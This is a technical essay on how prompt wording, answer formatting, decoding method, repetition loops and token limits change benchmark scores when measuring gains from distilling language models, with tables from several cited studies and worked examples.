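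Lu and Liu scored these tests by log-likelihood and put solved examples in the prompt, so the numbers would differ under zero-shot greedy decoding. The floor could even be lower with greedy decoding, because a student that generates text without choosing an option can't score by chance. Easier questions keep scores above the floor. On ARC's Easy Set, the same undistilled student scored 62.8 percent, its distilled versions scored between 59.5 and 65.7, and the teachers scored between 47.3 and 76.5, which leaves room for a better or worse teacher to make a visible difference.

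## How the wording of the prompt changes the score

Training a student model on a teacher's answers makes it familiar with one way of asking and answering questions. A zero-shot test prompt may or may not resemble the prompts used in training, because "zero-shot" only means that the prompt contains no solved examples.

### What "zero-shot" leaves open

Anyone who writes a zero-shot prompt still has to decide on:

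- the instruction, which may be missing altogether or may explain the task at length;
- the system message, a block of general guidance that a chat model receives before the question;
- the chat template, the markers that separate the system message, the question and the answer;
- the option labels, such as "A.", "(A)" or "1)";
- whether to request reasoning before the answer;
- the answer format, such as a last line reading "The answer is C".

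Replacing lettered answer options with numbered ones on ARC-Challenge completely reversed the ranking of four open models in *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025).

There may be no neutral way to choose a chat template. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) points out that using each model's own format can change how difficult the task is, while using one standard format disadvantages models trained on another. A distilled student has usually learned a template that the undistilled student has not, so either choice affects the measured gain from distillation.

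The template can also determine whether a model reasons. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) fine-tuned reasoning models on answers that came without reasoning. When the training template omitted the reasoning block, 58 percent of Llama-R1-8B's answers on GSM8K had a valid reasoning trace, compared with 100 percent when the template kept an empty block.

Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing the evaluation code as well as the prompts, because the prompts printed in papers are often wrong or tidied up for human readers. The one-sentence protocol for the Proxy-KD experiment specifies none of the six choices.

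### One system message, opposite effects

Mitra and colleagues tested Orca 2 with two system messages, and the comparison shows how much a few general sentences can affect the score. One was empty. The other, called "cautious", told the model that it was Orca, a cautious assistant that follows instructions carefully, and added some remarks about being helpful and ethical. It didn't mention arithmetic, reasoning or answer formats.

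| Benchmark | 7B, empty | 7B, cautious | Change | 13B, empty | 13B, cautious | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.23 | 55.72 | +8.49 | 59.14 | 65.73 | +6.59 |
| BBH | 45.93 | 42.80 | −3.13 | 50.18 | 50.01 | −0.17 |
| MMLU | 53.70 | 53.91 | +0.21 | 57.73 | 59.32 | +1.59 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.41 | 74.83 | −3.58 | 83.36 | 79.95 | −3.41 |

The cautious message gave the smaller Orca 2 model 112 more correct answers on GSM8K but lowered its BBH and ARC scores by about 3 points. These shifts are large enough to change how it ranks against Llama-2-Chat-70B, a model ten times its size that scored 52.01 on GSM8K and 44.68 on BBH. With the empty message, the smaller Orca 2 scores below Llama-2-Chat-70B on GSM8K and above it on BBH. The cautious message reverses both rankings.

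Orca 2 was trained with this cautious message. To create the training data, Mitra and colleagues gave the teacher detailed instructions for each kind of task, such as a list of steps for putting a story's sentences in order. They then replaced those instructions with the cautious message in the student's copy, a technique they call prompt erasing. The student therefore learned to produce carefully worked answers when given this message. The message probably leads to longer reasoning, which would help with arithmetic.

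The losses on multiple-choice questions may have occurred because Orca 2 did not always choose an option. On a different benchmark, Mitra and colleagues noticed that Orca 2 with the cautious message sometimes wrote an open-ended response instead. If it did the same on ARC and BBH, the extraction program would have found no answer to mark. Longer reasoning might also have made the model get questions wrong that it would have got right by answering immediately.

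The message raises the 7B student's average score over the four benchmarks by only 0.5 points. But a researcher who used whichever message scored higher on each benchmark could report an average 2.2 points higher than with the empty message, without changing the model. Mitra and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting both sets of scores.

### The answer format as part of the gain

When researchers compare a distilled student with its undistilled version, part of the measured gain can come from learned formatting. A teacher's answers usually end in a uniform way because the researchers asked for that ending when they collected them, and the student learns to reproduce it. If the test requires the same ending, the distilled student has already been trained to produce it, while the undistilled student has only the prompt's instruction and may not follow it.

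Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, report an unusually clear case of prompt wording changing the score. Their method trains a student on easy problems with a weaker teacher, then on hard problems with a stronger one. For ARC-Challenge, the students were the base models Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. They were prompted to reason step by step and end with exactly the final answer, using greedy decoding with a limit of 256 tokens.

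Before distillation, the Qwen student scored 17.1 percent and the Llama student 7.7 percent, both below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. After ordinary distillation from a seven-billion-parameter teacher, they scored 45.4 and 34.7 percent. Cao and colleagues explain that the starting scores were low mainly because the base models often reasoned without giving a clearly formatted answer, and distillation quickly taught them the format.

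A model that always names an option, but picks it at random, scores 25 percent. Learning to name an option could therefore account for roughly 17 of the Llama student's 27 points of improvement and 8 of the Qwen student's 28. The base models probably already knew some science, in which case learning the format would account for even more. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the Llama student rose from 3.9 to 54.1 percent. Random guessing would get about half of those questions right, so learning the format could account for almost the whole gain.

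For GSM8K, Cao and colleagues started from instruction-tuned versions of these models, and ordinary distillation added only about 2 to 4 points. This is what we would expect if the undistilled students could already answer in the required form. But arithmetic and science questions differ in many other ways, so comparing their gains doesn't measure the effect of format.

The paper's main claim is much safer than the raw gains because it compares students that learned from answers in the same format. With the Qwen student, the new method reached 48.8 percent on ARC, against 45.5 for the best ordinary distillation. Answer format could still distort comparisons between students with different teachers. In the Proxy-KD experiment, some students imitated GPT-4 and others Llama-2-70B-Chat. If one teacher's way of ending an answer suited the extraction program better, its students would score higher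 for that reason alone, even though every student received the same prompts.

A student model can learn the format perfectly and still get the content wrong. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter student that had to look up a chain of numbers it was supposed to have learned. It followed the step-by-step format without error, but most of its lookups were wrong. For example, it gave 0135 instead of 8135. Distillation doesn't guarantee good formatting either. On a toxic-text classification test, Orca 1, the predecessor of Orca 2, gave its answer in the requested form only 79 percent of the time, while Orca 2 and the Llama 2 and WizardLM models all exceeded 96 percent.

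Reporting the share of usable answers makes it possible to divide a gain into two parts. Let f be the share of answers in a form the program can read, and a the accuracy among those answers. The score is f · a, and the gain from distillation is

f₁a₁ − f₀a₀ = (f₁ − f₀) · a₀ + f₁ · (a₁ − a₀)

where 0 marks the undistilled student and 1 the distilled one. The first term is the gain from formatting and the second is the gain in accuracy. Suppose the undistilled student gives a readable answer 60 percent of the time and is right in half of those cases, for a score of 30. The distilled student gives a readable answer 98 percent of the time and is right in 55 percent of those cases, for a score of 53.9. Of the 23.9-point gain, 19 points come from formatting and 4.9 from better answers.

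This division assumes that the undistilled student's unreadable answers would have been right as often as its readable ones. That may be false, since a model that fails to follow the problem is also likely to fail to follow the format. Mitra and colleagues computed f for their models and called it "format-OK".

### Separating format from ability

A more direct check is to mark the same answers twice, once strictly and once leniently. The two scores can differ greatly. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), the base version of Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200 under marking that mostly required a final line beginning with "ANSWER:". Spot checks showed that the model often reasoned to the correct answer but left out the line. The researchers had another language model extract the answers instead. They also mention writing a stricter prompt that gets the base model to produce the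 line reliably, or using only tasks with free-form answers.

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) measures how much of a gain on three benchmarks, including CSQA, came from formatting. Copies of a model debated mathematics problems, and the model then trained on the majority answers, without a stronger teacher. A strict marking program accepted only answers inside a special box command, while a lenient one also accepted phrases such as "The answer is A".

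The smaller model, Qwen2B, rose from 3.8 to 63.4 percent on CSQA under strict marking. Correct but badly formatted answers lost it 38.8 points before training and only 0.6 afterwards. Better formatting therefore accounted for 38.2 of the 59.6 points gained, or 64 percent. For Llama3B, which started at 53 percent, it accounted for 5.6 of 11 points. On the other two benchmarks the share was between 18 and 36 percent. The training problems were mathematical and CSQA tests common sense, so the improvement in formatting carried over to a different kind of question.

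The paper also attributes 69 to 100 percent of its gains to better reasoning. That figure corrects only for answers cut off by a 256-token limit, not for the effect of formatting.

The share due to formatting evidently depends on how badly a model formats its answers before training, and it can be small. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) compares two kinds of distillation. When the models had 2,048 tokens for reasoning, nearly all the baseline students' answers were already valid, and correcting every invalid one would have closed only a small part of the gap between the two methods.

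Lenient marking can also cause errors. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a program that searched the whole response and took the last option mentioned as the answer. This lowered the scores of models that stated an answer and then explained why the other options were wrong. On one test, it gave a fine-tuned model a false lead of 29.8 points.

Another control is to give the undistilled student a few-shot prompt, so that it can copy the format from the examples. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports that untrained Llama 2 and Llama 3 models both gave far fewer unreadable answers to bar exam questions when the prompt included an example. Asking for the answer in JSON, a structured data format, also helped somewhat in the zero-shot case. Examples may also teach the undistilled student something about the task, so this control could understate the benefit of distillation.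 A gain that remains with this control is therefore more convincing.

Researchers can also train a second copy of the student on format alone. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), some models received a reward only for putting their answers in the right format. This usually added less than 5 points, although one model went from 20.6 to 28.2 percent on one benchmark. The full training method generally did better. According to the paper, it would have no advantage on a very easy benchmark where a model needs only the right format to score almost perfectly.

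A control for distillation could train the undistilled student on its own answers, right and wrong, with only the endings rewritten. This model would learn the format without seeing any of the teacher's reasoning. The distilled student's lead over it would be a better estimate of what the teacher contributed.

The timing of an improvement also helps show whether it comes from better formatting. *WildSci* (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice science questions and tested it repeatedly on MMLU-Pro. A program could extract an answer from 88.86 percent of the model's responses by the fifth training step and from about 95 percent by the twentieth. Accuracy kept rising after that, so formatting can't explain the later gains. Distillation researchers who save copies of the student during training could run the same check with little extra work.

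### How far rewording moves a score

Harmless changes to a prompt can shift a score a lot, partly because of formatting habits. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied changes that leave every instruction intact. They wrote a small grammar of prompt layouts, which could turn "Passage:" into "PASSAGE:", replace a colon with a dash, or number the options with Roman numerals. They then tested ten random layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

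The median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points. For the Llama 2 models, the gap was at least 15 points on a fifth of the tasks, and the largest, for Llama-2-13B, was 76 points. Larger models, instruction training and additional examples didn't eliminate the effect. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, so changing the layout could also change how the models ranked. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points with one layout, there was a 14 percent chance that a different layout would reverse their order, again by at least 2 points.

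Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, 15 of them from BBH. They removed the bad paraphrases by hand, which left about 175 for each BBH task. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of one model by 28 percent and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46 percent.

To measure how well the paraphrases agreed on a ranking of the models, they used Kendall's W:

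W = 12 · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of paraphrases, n is the number of models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks over all paraphrases, and R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if every paraphrase ranks the models identically and near 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. On the BBH tasks W ranged from 0.63 to 0.87, so the rankings mostly agreed, but on one task the model T0pp came first with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

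Both studies are from the early years of chat models and used rigid scoring. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities of the valid answers, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on BBH. Hua and colleagues argue that rigid scoring causes most of the sensitivity to prompt wording. They tested seven instruction-trained models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, always with greedy decoding. They scored the multiple-choice tests twice, first by log-likelihood and then by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether a written answer matched the correct one.

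On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25 and 90 percent under log-likelihood scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper gives the range with the judge as 17 points, but that is impossible with 12 templates and so small a deviation, so the true range is probably 1.7. Switching to the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings from different templates from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a conventional program that recognized equivalent mathematical expressions produced rankings about as stable as the judge's.

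The older data fits this explanation. Mizrahi and colleagues added an example of the answer format to their BBH prompts because models struggled without it. Agreement on those tasks was much higher than on their simple language tasks, where W was between 0.27 and 0.54. The tasks and models also differed, so this is only suggestive.

The argument is convincing for instruction-trained models, but it has limits that matter for distillation. Hua and colleagues didn't test base models, which are often the undistilled students and are the most likely to miss an instruction. The judge's rankings were also less stable when the models were close in ability. For the same four open models, the correlation was 0.74 on OpenbookQA, another science test, and only 0.50 on GPQA, where adding three proprietary models raised it to 0.90. Students that differ only in distillation method are usually close in ability,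 so the lower figures are more relevant to them.

Individual answers can also change when the total score is stable. Human markers checked the model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on 86 percent of the ARC questions and 68 percent of the MATH questions. On the rest, whether it answered correctly depended on the template, but the gains and losses mostly canceled out.

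Rewording the prompt probably moves an ARC score by about a point for two distilled students with sound marking. The four open models had standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.1 points when the judge marked their answers. The older and much larger figures are a better guide for an undistilled base model, or for any model under rigid marking. Neither estimate covers a change that makes a model reason differently, as Orca 2's cautious message probably did.

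### Why examples and reasoning prompts change the gap

Solved examples in a prompt show a model the answer format, the kind of task and the expected style of solution. A distilled student has already learned much of this. That may be why Orca 2 gained less from prompt examples than larger models did, even though Mitra and colleagues included 55,000 few-shot examples in its training data.

The choice of prompt can make a student look much closer to a larger model. In Mitra and colleagues' zero-shot tests on MMLU, the 13-billion-parameter Orca 2 scored 57.73 percent and Llama-2-Chat-70B scored 58.54. The published few-shot score for Llama 2 70B is 68.9, about 11 points above Orca 2's zero-shot score. Llama 2's few-shot score may be higher partly because it comes from the base model instead of the chat version.

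Asking for a chain of thought also affects models unequally. The undistilled student may need the request more than a student trained on long explanations, so leaving it out can make distillation look more valuable. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) shows a similar pattern in a task where models weigh conflicting documents. With a detailed prompt, the untuned models' answers were about as well supported by the documents as the fine-tuned models' answers. With the prompt cut to forty words, the untuned models' support scores collapsed toward zero, while the fine-tuned models' scores barely changed.

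A prompt that allows reasoning can narrow or widen the gap between student and teacher. Mitra and colleagues note that a model like GPT-4 may directly solve a problem that a small model can solve only in steps, so such a prompt should narrow the gap. On long problems, though, a small model has more chances to make a mistake. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes eight steps correctly in 92 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time.

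How much a student benefits from reasoning also depends on its size. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) distilled a teacher with 235 billion parameters into students of five sizes, training each on either reasoning traces or ordinary answers. On open-ended general questions, the reasoning traces added 16.4 points for the smallest student (0.5 billion parameters), 23.5 for the next (1.5 billion) and 8.1 for the largest (14 billion). A jury of language models marked the answers, so formatting is unlikely to explain these differences.

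A student trained on long explanations could lose points if the prompt requires a single letter. *From Style to Facts* (2025) found that fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Pro on reasoning problems gave the best results on reasoning tests but weaker results on direct questions. Reasoning text also makes the final answer harder to extract. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition on linguistics puzzles, 33 teams tried chain of thought. It lowered scores on average, partly for this reason, and none of the top six teams kept it.

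The strongest models lose points to formatting too. In the same competition, cleaning up the answers before marking raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 percent. A student model that has learned the required format exactly could therefore seem close to such a teacher in ability when the teacher has lost many of its points to formatting.

Prompt erasing puts the teacher at a further disadvantage. Mitra and colleagues show GPT-4 failing a story-ordering problem with its default prompt and with two general requests for explanation, then solving it with detailed instructions. Orca 2 was trained on answers that GPT-4, its teacher, produced with similarly detailed instructions, but in the benchmark tests GPT-4 got the same plain prompts as the other models. To measure how much of the teacher's ability the student acquired, researchers would also need to test the teacher with the instructions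 that produced the training data.

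## What greedy decoding measures and where it misleads

Greedy decoding, one method for choosing each token, tests only one of the many answers a model could give to a question. That answer isn't always the model's most probable one, and even when it is correct, the model might get the same question wrong on most sampled attempts.

### The most probable token and the most probable answer

The correct answer to the earlier pencil problem is 39. Suppose the student can begin its solution in two ways. We treat each beginning as a single token and the rest of the solution as one more choice.

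| Beginning | Probability | Final answer | Probability after this beginning | Probability of the whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's 90 pencils | 60% | 78 (forgets Tuesday) | 40% | 24% |
| Monday's 90 pencils | 60% | 39 | 30% | 18% |
| Monday's 90 pencils | 60% | 45 (halves the 90) | 30% | 18% |
| 14 times 12 | 40% | 39 | 90% | 36% |
| 14 times 12 | 40% | 78 (forgets Tuesday) | 10% | 4% |

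Greedy decoding starts with Monday's pencils, because that beginning has a probability of 60 percent and the multiplication has 40 percent. It then picks 78, which is wrong. The most probable complete solution starts with the multiplication and ends in 39, the correct answer. Over both beginnings, 39 has a total probability of 54 percent, 78 has 28 percent and 45 has 18 percent. The student would therefore solve this problem 54 percent of the time if it sampled its answers at temperature 1, but it never solves it with greedy decoding.

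Greedy decoding can also overstate how often the student is right. Suppose that on a second problem the student writes only the answer, giving the right one with 30 percent probability and each of seven wrong ones with 10 percent. Greedy decoding is then right every time, while sampling is right 30 percent of the time. Over the two problems, the greedy score is 50 percent and the average sampled score is 42 percent.

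For a benchmark with N questions, the two quantities are

greedy score = (1/N) · Σ gᵢ

mean sampled score = (1/N) · Σ pᵢ

where gᵢ is 1 if the greedy answer to question i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and pᵢ is the probability that a sampled answer is right. Greedy decoding in effect rounds every pᵢ to 0 or 1, and sometimes rounds it the wrong way. The two scores can come out close because these errors cancel, so similar totals don't show that a student answers consistently. Researchers can't compute pᵢ directly and estimate it by sampling several answers to each question.

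### Small chat models that did much worse when sampled

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured both greedy and sampled scores for the chat models of the time. It sampled 128 answers to each GSM8K problem and 32 to each question in MMLU-Redux, a hand-checked subset of MMLU.

| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | MMLU-Redux, greedy | MMLU-Redux, sampled |
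|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 31.7 | 14.3 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 63.1 | 36.5 | 42.6 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 61.0 or 64.4 | 61.7 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 74.5 | 73.1 | 52.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.6 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 | 83.8 | 82.6 | 82.4 |

(The paper gives two different greedy MMLU-Redux scores for Qwen2-7B.)

On GSM8K, every model scored lower with sampling than with greedy decoding, and the smallest model lost more than half its score. Qwen2-7B beat Yi-1.5-6B by 9 points with greedy decoding but trailed it by about 1 point with sampling. MMLU-Redux scores changed by at most 3 points, which Song and colleagues attribute to the small number of possible answers. A reasoning error may still lead to the same option, but in arithmetic it usually changes the final number.

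These figures matter for distillation because students are usually small. Even if all of Qwen2-0.5B's sampled successes came on problems that it also solved greedily, it would solve those problems only 45 percent of the time when sampled (14.3 divided by 31.7). The greedy score counts each of them as fully solved, so 31.7 percent greatly overstates the share of problems the model can reliably solve.

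One of the paper's examples makes the point more strongly than Song and colleagues intended. Manny pays $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if they end up costing more than $10 per class he attends. The problem asks how many he can miss. He has to attend six, so the answer is 4. Qwen2-7B got 4 with greedy decoding and was wrong in 89 percent of its samples. But its greedy solution divides $60 by ten classes to get $6 per class, then subtracts those 6 dollars from the ten classes and reaches the right number by coincidence.

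The size of the gap depends heavily on how the researchers sampled. They used temperature 1 and left every token available. If each token has a 0.2 percent chance of being a harmful slip, 26 percent of 150-token solutions will contain at least one. Greedy decoding removes this risk, and many evaluations reduce it with a lower temperature or with top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up, say, 95 percent of the probability. The gap would probably be smaller under those milder settings.

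There are two more reasons for caution about the GSM8K figures. Song and colleagues mention that their setup may not have been zero-shot. Their runs also vary more than ordinary sampling can explain. If a model's successes on different questions were independent, the standard deviation between runs on 1,319 questions couldn't exceed about 1.4 points, but they report 3.2 for Qwen2-1.5B, so something else must have affected many questions at once.

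Newer models don't always score much lower with sampling than with greedy decoding. In *LoOPSD*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) distilled models from copies of themselves that run some layers twice, then tested the students and the original models on GSM8K at several temperatures. Between temperatures 0 and 1, the original Qwen3-1.7B went from 42.4 to 41.7 percent and the original Qwen3-4B from 74.9 to 73.9, while the distilled Qwen3-4B rose from 89.7 to 91.2. These runs had one sample per question and a tight limit on reasoning length, and the final answer after the reasoning was always decoded greedily. They still show that a small model's accuracy doesn't have to collapse at temperature 1. A student's reliability has to be measured, because its size and greedy score aren't enough to predict it.

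### Reasoning models that repeat themselves

Greedy decoding can also make a model look worse than it is. Reasoning models write long chains of thought, and with greedy decoding they sometimes repeat the same text until they reach the token limit.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics contest. For each problem they collected 20 answers at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (30 consecutive words or tokens) at least 20 times.

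| Model | Answers that loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (teacher) | 4% |
| OpenThinker3-7B (student of QwQ-32B) | 10% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B (student of QwQ-32B) | 30% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |

The two OpenThinker3 models were trained on reasoning from QwQ-32B, yet the smaller one loops more than seven times as often as its teacher. If it had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would loop no more than the teacher does. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause. The percentages depend on how looping is defined. When they required only a 10-gram repeated ten times, the rate for QwQ-32B rose to 49 percent, but nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula that the model used often. Modest changes to the stricter definition did not change the order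 of the models.

Looping usually increases with difficulty. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 percent of the hardest problems and 13 percent of the easiest. Most GSM8K and ARC questions are far easier than AIME, so a student should loop less on them. Looping is more likely on the competition problems in AGIEval. Two ordinary chat models also looped far less than related reasoning models. The students in the Proxy-KD experiment trained on general GPT-4 answers, so looping probably did not cause a large share of their errors.

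Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, however, looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. Its output often gave the answer and then kept repeating that the answer would now be written in plain text.

### How an easy step beats a hard one

Pipis and colleagues give a simple mathematical account of how a student can loop when its teacher doesn't. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher takes the correct next step with 70 percent probability and restates a known fact with 30 percent. Suppose also that there are five equally common kinds of problem, each with its own correct step, and that the student can't tell them apart. Restating the fact is the same easy move in all five.

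The student's training loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each move occurs across the training data. It therefore gives 30 percent probability to restating the fact and 14 percent to each of the five steps. Under greedy decoding, the teacher moves forward because it gives that move 70 percent probability, while the student restates the fact because it gives no single step more than 14 percent. The student's probabilities are then the same as before, so it restates the fact again.

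Their Proposition 3.1 states this for any number of cases. If the teacher takes the easy action with probability p, and the student can't distinguish n equally likely situations that each call for a different hard action, the best-fitting student has

P(easy action) = p

P(each hard action) = (1 − p) / n

Greedy decoding picks the easy action once n is greater than (1 − p)/p. With p at 0.3, three indistinguishable situations are enough, because each hard action then has a probability of only 23 percent. Real student models rarely fail to distinguish situations this completely, but the same effect occurs to a lesser degree whenever a small model treats different situations as alike.

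A higher temperature helps the student get out of the loop. In the example with five situations, it repeats the easy step 90 percent of the time at temperature 0.2, 48 percent at 0.5 and 30 percent at 1. But when it does move forward, it picks the correct step only one time in five at every temperature, so it loops less without having learned anything about the problem.

The researchers tested this idea by training a small model to navigate a graph with five paths leading from a central point. The training examples moved toward the goal with 70 percent probability and returned to the start with 30 percent. With greedy decoding, the model kept going back and forth between the start and the center. It reached the goal 5.5 percent of the time, whereas picking a path at random would succeed 20 percent of the time. Higher temperatures raised the model's success rate only to about 20 percent.

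In a second version, the training examples also included wrong turns followed by another try. At temperature 1, the model reached the goal 72 percent of the time and took 67 steps on average. A model that had learned the task perfectly would almost always reach the goal within the same limit, taking 25 steps on average.

Raising the temperature sometimes eliminates nearly all failures. In another experiment, the choice among the five paths in the training examples was random, so there was no hard step to learn. The trained model still slightly favored some paths each time it returned to the center, so under greedy decoding it kept entering the same dead ends and succeeded 44 percent of the time. At the higher temperatures tested, it succeeded about 99 percent of the time, and at temperature 1 its walks were no longer than the ideal ones. How much a higher temperature helps therefore depends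 on how large the student's errors are.

These graphs are much simpler than real mathematics, but one AIME problem gives some direct evidence. The researchers stopped OpenThinker3-1.5B just before its final loop, then had it and its teacher, QwQ-32B, each continue from there five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time, and the teacher never did. They then sampled 50 longer continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for useful insights. GPT-5 found useful insights in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. At temperature 1, the student's count rose to 8, compared with 32 for the teacher. This is a single problem, but the results fit well with the explanation that the student gives the step it needs too little probability for greedy decoding to choose it.

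Pipis and colleagues report that most developers of reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops, and cite the download pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as examples. A greedy benchmark therefore runs these models outside their recommended settings. A repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, might also reduce loops, but it can hurt arithmetic. Song and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B did best on GSM8K with a setting that slightly encouraged repetition, probably because a solution has to reuse the numbers in the question.

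### One distillation experiment, two very different gains

The choice of decoding method can change how much distillation appears to help. In *LEGO-OPD*, Shin, Chang and Ye (2026) scored the same models with both decoding methods. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities its teacher assigns at each token. The student has two billion parameters and reads both images and text. The standard method uses one four-billion-parameter teacher, and LEGO-OPD adds a text-only teacher of the same size. The table gives the average score over five text-only tests and the score on one of them, MMLU-Pro.

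| Model | Text average, sampled | Text average, greedy | MMLU-Pro, sampled | MMLU-Pro, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistilled student | 51.9 | 37.3 | 43.6 | 43.3 |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 51.7 | 38.4 | 45.5 | 24.7 |
| LEGO-OPD | 56.0 | 51.9 | 47.2 | 44.8 |
| Teacher (image and text) | 68.8 | 57.9 | 62.9 | 38.8 |

LEGO-OPD improves the text average by 4.1 points with sampling and by 14.6 points with greedy decoding. The gains differ because switching from sampling to greedy decoding lowers the undistilled student's average by 14.6 points and the distilled student's by only 4.1. More than 10 points of the greedy gain therefore come from the distilled student's smaller drop. The smaller drop is a real improvement, but a paper that reported only greedy scores would probably present all 14.6 points as better reasoning.

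On MMLU-Pro, standard distillation raises the student's score by 1.9 points with sampling but lowers it by 18.5 with greedy decoding. The teacher leads the undistilled student by 19 points with sampling and trails it by 4.5 with greedy decoding, so someone who saw only the greedy scores could conclude that the student had nothing to learn from this teacher.

Shin and colleagues don't explain these drops. Loops that ran to the 12,384-token limit are a plausible cause, but something particular to MMLU-Pro may also have contributed. It was the only test with five solved examples in the prompt, and the teacher lost less than 3 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Shin and colleagues usually got higher scores with sampling than with greedy decoding, the opposite of what Song and colleagues found. The newer experiment sampled at temperature 0.9 and excluded the least probable tokens,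 which avoids many of the mistakes that pure sampling allows.

### How token limits turn long answers into wrong ones

A model that reaches the token limit before it finishes usually loses the point because its answer is too long, even if its reasoning was correct so far. Its text usually has no final answer, so the marking program records a 0. A lenient program may instead take a number from the middle of the calculation as the answer.

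Fan and colleagues allowed the model 400 tokens for reasoning, then prompted it to answer in at most 128 more. A model that reaches the 400-token limit has to answer from unfinished reasoning. On GSM8K, the original Qwen3-4B scored 75.0 percent and Qwen3-8B only 76.0, so the limit may have held down both scores more than the models' ability did.

Distillation raised Qwen3-4B's score from 75.0 to 89.8 percent and cut its average output from 385 tokens to 300. Part of the gain probably came from finishing more answers within the token limit. The comparison method CRISP helps show how large that part could be. Its teacher is the same model instructed to reason concisely, so it has no knowledge that the student lacks. CRISP raised the score to 87.7 percent, a gain of 12.7 points compared with 14.8 for the new method.

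Shorter answers can't explain all the gains, however. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, the distilled Qwen3-1.7B scored 61.4 percent, compared with 31.7 percent for the original, even though it used slightly more reasoning tokens (an average of 393, compared with 379). It may have learned to reach the important steps earlier, or to reason better. Rerunning both models with a much higher token limit would help separate these explanations.

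A token limit can also favor a distilled student if its training data was written under the same limit. Cao and colleagues allowed 256 tokens per answer on ARC, 512 on GSM8K and 1,024 on MATH, and applied the same limits when the teachers wrote the training solutions. The distilled students therefore practiced on text that fit the limits, while the undistilled students had no such practice. Besides missing the required format, some of the undistilled students' ARC answers may have reached the limit before they were complete.

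Token limits like these are far too low for reasoning models on hard problems. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, tested three Qwen3 models on contest mathematics. The models' answers averaged 18,013 tokens in thinking mode, in which the model writes out a long chain of thought, and 5,510 tokens without it.

Distillation can change these lengths a great deal. Li and colleagues trained the models to imitate frozen copies of themselves that could also see the reference solutions. When only the teacher used thinking mode, average accuracy rose from 15.8 to 19.6 percent, but the student's answers grew from 5,510 to 14,093 tokens. An 8,000-token limit could easily have made this modest gain look like a loss. When neither used thinking mode, answers grew almost as much and accuracy fell to 15.2 percent.

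Researchers can detect the problem by reporting what share of each model's answers reached the limit. If that share is high, they can raise the limit and test again. Answers that were merely long will then finish, while most of those stuck in a loop will keep repeating.

### What distillation papers reported in 2026

By 2026, distillation researchers no longer agreed on how to decode. These four papers all test reasoning.

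| Paper | Main reasoning scores | Second decoding method | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Greedy | – | GSM8K, MATH, StrategyQA, ARC-Challenge |
| Fan and colleagues | Greedy | One sample at each of three temperatures, on GSM8K | GSM8K, GSM-Plus, SVAMP, MATH-500, ProofWriter |
| Shin and colleagues | Mean of five samples | Greedy, on every reasoning test | Eleven tests, including MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro |
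| Li and colleagues | Mean of eight samples in mathematics, four in programming | – | Four mathematics contests and three programming tests |

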